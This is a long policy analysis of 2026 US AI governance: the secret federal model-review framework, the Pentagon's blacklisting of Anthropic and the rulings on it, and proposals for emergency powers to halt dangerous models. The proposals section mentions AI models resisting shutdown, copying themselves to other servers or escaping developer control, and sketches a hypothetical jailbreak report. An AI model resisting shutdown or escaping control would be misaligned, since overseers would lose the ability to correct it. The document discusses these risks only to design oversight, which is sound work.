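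The administration finished the framework for the voluntary review by its 1 August deadline but chose not to publish it. Although the tests and thresholds are classified, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

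*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The review covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, a developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in the review.

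Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are excluded. This is strange from a safety point of view, because testing before release matters most for models that a developer cannot recall. The administration may have wanted to avoid slowing American open models while Chinese developers were advancing quickly.

Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the review. That spares them the work, but they cannot see the rules they might face later. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

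In September, the government released 132 pages of records in response to a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a campaign group. The AI researcher Gary Marcus received a copy and judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

OpenAI put its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, through the review, and Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to disclose the results or that a review took place. Astra also went to a limited set of organisations first, with wider access to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI itself had slowed the release after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical"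 level for hacking, so the staged launch is not clear evidence of government influence.

The Office of the National Cyber Director has since made another informal request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Greek in Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*. Anthropic appears to have agreed, at least for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it did not share with UK AISI. UK AISI did test Astra before its release. A developer can easily comply with such a request, but doing so can deny early access to one of the best-funded testing bodies in the world.

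The American testers are in a weaker position. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money and influence, but they would also make it harder for a developer to tell whether a request to hold back a model was prompted by the test results or by the president's staff.

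## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the legal limits on pressure

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label more often associated with foreign adversaries. The department does not supervise AI developers and was acting as Anthropic's customer, but its threat could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. It also wanted Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, whereas officials in the other cases wanted developers to be more cautious.

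### Two restrictions on military use

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers. The military could use Claude for offensive hacking, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

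In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing wider use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

The department mainly argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which would be a serious weakness in a fast-moving attack. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Dario Amodei told the department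 that Anthropic had no objection to it.

Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not have dealt with his concern. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the department and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

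Both positions were reasonable for parties negotiating a contract. Since the department could turn down a model with conditions it disliked and Anthropic could refuse to sell one without them, they could have settled the dispute by ending the contract.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He said that if the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

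These threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The department could have answered that it valued the model but feared depending on a supplier that might refuse to help. That would explain why it wanted different terms, but it would not show that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a phase-out of up to six months for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That ban went much further than removing Claude from military systems. A firm that sold boots to the army, for instance, would have had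 to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

### What the designation does in law

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military and intelligence systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. The secretary must first decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

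The other statute is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court order that traces this second designation to a decision Hegseth made on the same day. The 2018 Act is broader because it covers the risk that "any person," adversary or not, may manipulate a product.

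A designation affects government purchasing. The department can refuse to buy from the company and can forbid its contractors to use the company's products in their work for the department. It does not make the products illegal or stop contractors from using them for other clients. The government's four measures therefore differed in scope, and they have fared differently in court:

| Measure | What it did | Result by late November 2026 |
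|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | A California court ruled that most of the agencies sued had acted unlawfully in following it |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | The same court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from supplying the department's national security systems | The same court ruled it unlawful |
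| Designation under section 4713 | Let the department remove Claude and bar it from contractors' defence work | An appeals court in Washington upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The effect on customers

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts about the government's actions. Defence contractors began checking how much they depended on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Outside defence, one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

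In a forecast made for a lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had continued to grow. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked most of the measures on 26 March, before they could take full effect.

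Investors bought Anthropic's shares when it listed in November, even though the narrower ban on defence work remained in force. That suggests the company can do without the Pentagon as a customer. It is harder to know whether it could have grown as quickly if every defence contractor had also had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. A contractor that relies on Claude for federal work may breach its contract or have to rebuild its product, even though Anthropic won in California.

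### Purchasing as a way to apply pressure

Purchasing conditions can work well. A department would not need a new law to buy only models that had passed an independent security test. Developers might then put all their models through the same test, since maintaining a separate version for the government costs money.

A buyer can exert much more pressure when it can also affect sales to others. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. If Anthropic stood to lose $2 billion in 2026, the low end of "multiple billions", refusing would have cost it twenty times that annual amount. Much of the difference probably came from Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order.

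Such a loss can exceed the harm done by an order. The Commerce Department's June export order did more immediate damage, but it ended within three weeks, while the March designation had no end date. Anthropic could have tried to end the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but Trump had said the government would not do business with the company again.

A purchaser's interests can also conflict with a safety supervisor's. A military buyer has good reasons to want a model that rarely refuses, while a supervisor may want stronger refusals. The National Security Agency, which helps decide which models need early government review, is part of the department that blacklisted Anthropic. A developer might reasonably hesitate to tell the agency about restrictions that the department's buyers could object to.

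### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes have different routes of appeal. The California case covered the two social media posts and the section 3252 designation. Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The official justification was a four-page risk assessment that Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote on the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. The department's own rules required the assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary.

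Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to models running on the department's systems, and the department stopped relying on the claim. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought it unlikely that Michael would have written this to a company he considered a saboteur.

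The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, upheld the designation by two votes to one.

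Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for its decision. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, his main reason was that Anthropic could train its restrictions into Claude, so a defence system might fail to act when the military expected it to. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions on AI policy.

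The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. The rulings can be consistent because the statutes are worded differently, and a company can manipulate a product without being an adversary.

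Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism was the decisive motive, while Katsas thought it was the refused contract term. The wording does not settle the disagreement, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and after the same dispute. Lin has the better evidence on the wider measures, because Hegseth and Trump attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in the posts themselves, and a ban on unrelated business does nothing to protect a weapons system. The department's case is stronger on the narrower question of whether it should have to rely on a model whose maker objects to some lawful uses.

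Even then, the department could protect itself by testing each new version before deciding whether to use it, and Anthropic cannot alter a model once the military has installed it. Katsas's concern about training is still reasonable, since a test may not reveal every refusal, but the department conceded in California that the same is true of any developer's model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. In her view, Congress was thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries, while Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. The majority's reasoning could also discourage safety work, because developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, or at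 least to offer the military a version without them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November and said the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) said the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

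### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The designation was a formal act that Anthropic could challenge. Most pressure on developers is less formal, and the main constitutional limit on it comes from two Supreme Court cases about the First Amendment.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone. But it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and sent the lists to the police. An officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the titles, and the distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. The distributor was legally free to ignore the notices, but the justices recognised that people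 do not lightly ignore veiled threats from officials.

The Court still allowed ordinary supervision, saying that officials could talk privately with a distributor to help it comply with the law. A bank examiner or an AI supervisor does much the same when warning a company that it may be breaking a rule.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) is more relevant here because it concerned a financial supervisor. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. After a school shooting in 2018, she sent guidance letters urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights. The NRA also alleged that she had privately met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

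The justices unanimously held that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. A supervisor may enforce insurance law against companies, criticise the NRA and urge companies to avoid it, but she may not threaten to use her official powers against a company to punish or suppress somebody's speech. An offer of leniency can also be a threat, because it implies harsher treatment for a company that refuses.

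The Court asked whether a reasonable person would understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. To judge this, lower courts had looked at four things:

- the official's wording and tone;
- the official's power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

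No single factor decides the matter, but a supervisor with broad powers has to be more careful than an official who can only complain. This is awkward for supervisors, whose requests work partly because escalation is possible. The Court objected to using the threat of escalation against speech but did not forbid it in general, so a supervisor can still warn a bank about its liquidity.

Hegseth's ultimatum would easily count as a threat by this test, because he had broad powers, named the consequences and set a deadline. It is harder to tell whether he was trying to punish speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing it for speaking, but that Trump's and Hegseth's insults were close to an admission that Anthropic's views were part of the reason. Lin cited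 *Vullo* when she rejected the government's claim that a dispute about business terms could not involve speech.

### Three requests to an AI developer

No court is known to have applied these cases to an informal request about testing, releasing or changing an AI model. The following examples are therefore predictions, and the details of a real request could change them.

A request to **share test results** is probably the safest kind. Suppose officials ask a developer for its tests of a model's hacking ability because they want to protect hospitals. They are seeking facts for a purpose unrelated to anyone's opinions, and the developer can still say and sell what it likes. Even a warning that they may use a lawful power to demand the results would usually be acceptable.

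The answer could change if officials asked about political content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A demand for tests of how a model discusses the president might face similar objections. The officials' legal position would also be weaker if they asked only a developer that had criticised them.

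**Delaying a release.** A request to postpone a model because it can find and exploit software flaws is about what the model can do. The US request that delayed GPT-5.6 seems to have been of this kind, so OpenAI would have difficulty with a claim under *Vullo* even if it had felt threatened by the earlier order against Anthropic. Its claim would be stronger if officials had mentioned its political donations, or had let a competitor friendlier to the government release an equally capable model.

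The developer of an open model might argue that publishing the model's weights is publishing information, and that officials who make it wait are restricting speech in advance. Some appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech. But programmers read source code, while weights are billions of numbers that mean very little to a human reader. The Supreme Court has not decided whether publishing weights is protected.

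A request to change what a model may say is the most exposed to challenge, because officials would be asking the developer to suppress certain words or ideas. If an official with power over export licences told a developer that its chatbot was too critical of the government and that its next licence might take longer, the facts would be very close to those of *Bantam Books*. A public complaint from the same official, without any hint of consequences, would probably be lawful.

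A request to stop a model from giving instructions for a nerve agent also concerns content, but officials could defend it more easily because they would be trying to prevent a specific and serious harm, and the developer could comply without favouring any political view. In-between cases are harder because officials might call an answer about vaccines or an election dangerous misinformation, while the developer or its users regard it as a legitimate opinion.

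Courts have also not settled whose speech a model's answer is, or whether it is anyone's. The developer chooses the training methods and some of the values the model should express, but does not write the answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. If model output does not count as the developer's speech, the developer may have to rely on its users' right to receive information.

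The government has more freedom over a model it buys for itself. It can ask for a version that writes in a certain style or answers questions about weapons, much as it can tell a contractor what to put in a government leaflet. Its legal position would be much weaker if it made the purchase depend on the developer changing the version that the public uses.

Even a strong claim may never reach a court. A developer that wants government contracts or export licences may prefer to change its model quietly, and its users may not learn why the answers changed. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who said officials had pressured platforms to remove posts lacked standing to sue, partly because they could not show that the pressure had caused the removals. Suing the official personally may not help either. The NRA won its case at the Supreme Court, but in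 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

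## Proposals for a legal power to stop a model

In 2026, American officials who wanted to stop a model had to use export law or hope that the developer would cooperate. Several proposals from that year would create a legal power specifically for stopping models. They differ mainly on whether a model should go offline before or after a judge sees the evidence.

### What the state laws allow

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate frontier developers. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar.

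The attorney general enforces SB 53 by seeking civil penalties, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained when it was considering the bill. California officials cannot order a developer to switch off a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The New York and Illinois laws rely on the same kind of disclosure, and neither appears to let officials order a shutdown.

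SB 53 also sets a high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below this threshold.

States can still use older laws to ask a court to stop a developer. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that by October, eight states suing OpenAI had asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. In November, California's attorney general filed a suit over the cyberattacks. A judge might grant such a ban, but the states would first have to show that OpenAI had probably broken a law that wasn't written with AI agents in mind.

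### California: an immediate order, then a judge

In September 2026 Newsom told two state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including a way to shut models down in an emergency. He had vetoed a bill containing a similar "kill switch" two years earlier. The agencies published their report on 16 November after consulting four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who devised "regulatory markets".

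Under the proposal, state officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The developer would have to comply immediately but could challenge the order and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

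The developer would get the first chance to act. State officials could step in if a company refused to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that officials could also step in if a company tried to contain its system and failed, and that a full shutdown would be a last resort.

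Each large developer would have to work out a containment plan with its cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent organisations would test the plan regularly and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests may be as useful as the order itself, since a developer cannot obey an order without the technical means to carry it out. The agencies concede that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

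The proposal also includes a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

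None of these proposals is law. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them on the issue.

### ARI: an order that lapses after 72 hours

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Under this plan, an emergency order also takes effect immediately, but it lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government asks, the order stays in force while the court considers it on a fast schedule, but lapses if the court has not ruled within a further fixed period. ARI does not say how long that period should be.

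Only senior officials in offices listed in the statute could issue an order, with advice from technical staff. They could halt training, internal use or release, recall a model already in service, or require a specific safeguard. To uphold the order, a court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI expects officials will rarely need this power because the rest of the plan gives them milder ones. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Government staff would test the models, and a standing team like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks would examine each company's practices. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their research is done by AI systems. The rules would cover only companies that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least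 $100 million on training in the past year. Congress would have to renew the whole regime after nine years.

### Anthropic: a judge decides first

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline, Dario Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported this power but warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". To try to address both concerns, the company later proposed letting a court decide whether to block a model.

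Anthropic sent its California version to Newsom on 15 October. Independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*. Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort. It also supported narrower steps, such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer. Five days later OpenAI sent Newsom its own letter, backing shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders.

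Anthropic was also circulating a draft federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess each developer and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report any such imminent risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Commerce could not suspend a model by itself, and that no other federal agency could suspend one at all.

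It is unclear how complete this protection would be. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, wrote that the court procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, officials who could not persuade a judge might still send the developer an export-control letter, as they did in June. To leave the decision to a judge, a bill would have to explicitly prevent officials from using export controls in this way.

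Cimino defended the court procedure on the grounds that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a meaningful legal standard. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said Anthropic was willing to discuss the point. Thezvi, responding to him, objected to the whole approach. He argued that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also noted that the June order showed the government can already do this, "except in a terrible ad hoc fashion".

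The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in the summer, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Thezvi agrees that Anthropic's draft is weaker overall but considers its power to halt a model's internal use a big improvement on earlier rules. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power.

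### The statements of 30 November

Amodei went further in the essay in which he announced Anthropic's own training delay. He proposed that companies assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and that a regulator be able to ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. UA.News reports that he also wants the law to forbid companies from training or deploying models above capability levels set by an agency unless they have suitable safeguards.

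He also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more powerful model to improve its successors, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The agency could extend the period considerably. This would give officials time to examine a model before it helped build the next one. If the danger lies in the speed of development, an emergency order would come too late for that examination.

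Amodei also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, Cimino had promised to revise that part.

A few hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing limits on how far an AI system may surpass humans. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. A company could move to the next level of capability only after proving that it had controlled the risks of that level. It would first have to prove that people can see and understand what the model is doing.

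OpenAI would track capability partly with "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparisons hard. Perplexity is also a poor measure of specific dangers, because two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly at hacking. Altman and Brockman did not explain what part the government would play or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits, so their proposal describes when a company should stop but does not give anyone the power to make it stop.

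### An industry body under a federal supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI developers. Google published its own version in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he wanted such a body working before the end of the year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another version, which the White House was reviewing in July.

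In Thomas's design, every American frontier developer would have to join the body. Its staff would examine how members select data, train models and monitor them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to settle. If they failed, a formal decision would follow, and the developer could appeal it to the body's board, then the federal supervisor and finally a federal court.

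The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor, which Thomas would build from part of CAISI, would handle large fines and suspensions of models already in use.

Thomas's procedure would work well for a developer whose tests were sloppy, because staff could ask for better ones long before anyone considered a suspension. But he does not describe an emergency order, and the procedure would be too slow to stop a model that was already helping someone attack a hospital, unless the supervisor could act without waiting for the appeals.

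### The designs side by side

Anthropic's letter and its draft bill share a column because both leave the decision to a judge.

| | California report | Anthropic's letter and draft bill | ARI | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing human control | Letter: near-term risk of catastrophic harm. Bill: imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Model has caused or may cause severe harm | Failed safety tests or broken rules |
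| **Proof** | Compelling evidence | An evaluator's assessment that persuades a judge | Substantial evidence | No set standard |
| **Who decides** | State officials | A judge, at the request of the attorney general (letter) or Commerce (bill) | Senior federal officials, then a judge | The body for lighter penalties, its federal supervisor for suspensions |
| **In force before review?** | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the developer appeals first |
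| **Narrowest measure?** | Required | Letter supports narrower steps | Possible, but not required | Lighter penalties for lesser faults |
| **Expiry** | When the imminent danger has passed | No fixed term reported | After 72 hours, unless the government goes to court | No fixed term |
| **Milder steps first** | The company's own containment plan | Evaluations and published risk reports | Standards, testing and examinations | Settlement, extra tests, monitoring |

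The California proposal requires officials to choose the narrowest measure, and ARI's proposal limits how long an order can last without a judge to 72 hours. Neither proposal has both rules, but they could easily be combined, since the first limits what an order covers and the second limits its duration.

### A jailbreak report under three of the designs

Suppose a company tells officials on a Thursday evening that its researchers have got past a new model's safeguards. As in June 2026, the model has found several software flaws and written code to demonstrate an attack on one. The developer says smaller models can do the same and offers to block the technique within a week. The dates and delays below are invented.

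**California.** State officials would contact the developer on Friday morning, because they could act only if it failed or refused to contain the problem. They would have to decide whether an offer to fix it within a week amounted to a refusal. If it did, they could issue an order that afternoon. But they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and code for a single attack, which smaller models can also write, would hardly be enough.

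If later tests showed that the same trick unlocked the model's most dangerous hacking abilities, officials would have a better case. Even then, they would have to consider blocking certain security requests before withdrawing the model. The developer could contest the evidence, the urgency and the breadth of the order in court, but it would have to obey in the meantime unless the judge suspended the order. Because the order would have no end date, a developer that had repaired the model might need to go back to court to prove that the danger had passed.

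Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need an independent evaluator's assessment to support its request. If the evaluator took four days to test the jailbreak and the full 72 hours to report it, and the judge took another two days, an order would come nine days after the first warning. The model would stay online throughout, so the developer could contest everything before losing any customers. It would probably win, because the evidence is far from showing an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

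The nine days might shrink in an obvious emergency. Cimino compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. As thezvi points out, that procedure lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. If the bill allowed the same, a judge might hear only the government's side and halt a model within a day. The draft would then be closer to California's design than it appears in the table, though officials would still have to convince someone outside their own department.

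Under ARI's plan, a senior official could issue an order after consulting technical advisers. An order issued on Friday at 5 p.m., for example, would lapse on Monday at 5 p.m. unless the government had gone to court. Officials would have the weekend to support a concern raised by phone with evidence that a judge could examine. In June, by Anthropic's account, the government offered only verbal evidence for its order, which lasted 18 days without a court ruling.

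In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, even if the judge would have reached a different one. If ARI intends that meaning, the government could win with a serious but disputed report. The developer's best argument would be the comparison with smaller models, because it bears directly on whether this model adds any danger.

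Officials might not need the emergency power. ARI says that when a company and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should halt until they resolve the dispute. The two sides disagreed about that in June. If "further deployment" includes serving existing customers, the regulator could take a model offline by disputing its safeguards, without meeting the 72-hour deadline. ARI presumably means new releases, but a statute would have to make that explicit.

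### The risk of stopping the wrong model

Officials might halt a model that is no more dangerous than its competitors. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, two competent officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test result. California's answer to this objection is narrow measures and a review after every order, ARI's is a short deadline, and Anthropic's is a judge at the start.

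Whether it makes sense to act before a judge has ruled depends on what the delay would cost. Leaving aside political effects, officials should stop the model first if:

*chance that the danger is real × harm during the review > cost of the shutdown during the review*

Suppose a shutdown costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day and a court needs five days to rule, for a total of $100 million. If the suspected danger would cause $10 billion of harm in those five days, stopping the model is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real is above 1 percent. If the harm would be $200 million, the chance has to be above 50 percent.

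This supports thezvi's position where the possible harm is enormous or permanent. It also creates a problem for any fixed standard of proof, since requiring "compelling evidence" is far too strict when a 2 percent chance of such harm would justify a brief shutdown. But a lower standard would let an official shut down almost any model by imagining a large enough disaster. ARI's short deadline is a reasonable compromise because it lets officials act on weaker evidence for three days, but not keep the model offline on a guess.

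### Political misuse

A president or governor could use a stop order against a company that had criticised the government, or spare one that had supported it. ARI would limit this risk through statutory criteria and court review. Anthropic would limit it by letting only one department ask for a suspension. Thomas assumes that after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can remove the leaders of any federal supervisor, so he relies on the industry body's board and would let only the board dismiss its own members.

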